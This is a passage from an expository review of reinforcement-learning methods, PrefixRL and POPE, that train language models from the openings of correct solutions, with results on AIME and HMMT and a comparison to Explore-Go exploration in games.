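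In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a method called PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 problems that a Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length to make three openings. They trained the model both to complete solutions from these openings and to solve the original problems. POPE, by Qu and colleagues, uses the openings of human solutions instead and picks the shortest one that lets the model succeed at least once.

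| | Explore-Go | PrefixRL | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new starting states | An exploration policy | The model's own correct solutions | Human solutions |
| Reason for choosing them | Variety | A realistic chance of success | A realistic chance of success |
| Share of attempts from the original start | About 2% (with K = 50) | 25% | 50% |
| Does the model train on the steps before the new start? | No | No | No |

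Like Explore-Go, both methods leave the main algorithm on-policy, because the current model generates everything it learns from. Training directly on the borrowed solutions worked less well. In the PrefixRL experiments, this direct training caused entropy to collapse, and reinforcement learning afterwards reduced it further, to as little as 0.01.

Both methods improved results on competition problems outside the training set, where the models received no partial solutions. PrefixRL raised the Llama model's success rate with one attempt from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. PrefixRL's lead over other training methods grew with the number of attempts, so it did more than make the model repeat its most likely solutions. With POPE, a Qwen model reached up to 58% with one attempt and 83% with 16, compared with 48% and 77% before training.

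In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems with partial solutions, and it still got better at the same problems without them. A model can only add text, so it could never have returned to the bare problem during training. A lookup table could not have improved on the bare problems, so the improvement must have come from the network treating the two situations as related. Exploration is supposed to help in unreachable game levels in the same way.

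The model did more than memorise the partial solutions. On one problem, about 90% of its attempts initially used a theorem that appeared in many of the partial solutions. During training, it gradually switched to a theorem it had used less than 2% of the time, and it did so both with and without the partial solution.

Qu and colleagues suggest that this transfer happens because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so an attempt that starts from a partial solution also revisits ideas from nearer the beginning. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the partial solution, it solved more problems with a partial solution but fewer without one.

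These results don't separate better generalisation from better learning. PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's, so the model may have done better on new problems simply because it had learned more. EDE's results on Procgen have the same weakness, unlike Explore-Go's result with PPO in Four Rooms.

### What carries over from games

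As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Explore-Go on a language model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Jiang and colleagues' work on exploration in games and notes that similar questions arise for language models, but only as background.

The first part of the argument from games applies well to language models. A language model trained by reinforcement learning also produces its own training data, which become less varied as it improves. In both fields, wider coverage during training does not reliably predict test performance, as Song and colleagues found with their first bonus and Weltevrede and colleagues found with TEE. Training on the task from new starting states also seems to work better than imitating the steps that led to those states.

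Pretraining changes what exploration has to achieve. An agent in Four Rooms starts with random weights, and varied experience helps it learn which details to ignore. A language model already has general features and many ways to solve a problem, so much of exploration's benefit may come from preserving those alternatives during training. Exploration could still help as implicit data augmentation, but none of these studies tested whether it removes spurious correlations from a language model.

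The argument about inaccurate values also needs changing for GRPO, which, unlike DQN, has no value network. It compares the final rewards of whole attempts, so errors can't spread through bootstrapping. If exploratory text harms a language model trained this way, the cause must be something else, such as memorisation or unstable updates.

Explore-Go's way of choosing starting states is the hardest part to transfer to language models. An agent in a grid can wander into a corner and still reach the goal, but random tokens soon become nonsense, and an unusual line of reasoning may lead nowhere. PrefixRL and POPE therefore start from the openings of correct solutions. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) comes closer to choosing states by what the agent has yet to learn. It adapts Go-Explore by generating a promising attempt, then branching from the points where the model was least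 certain. Its starting states still come from the model's attempts to solve the problem rather than from pure exploration.
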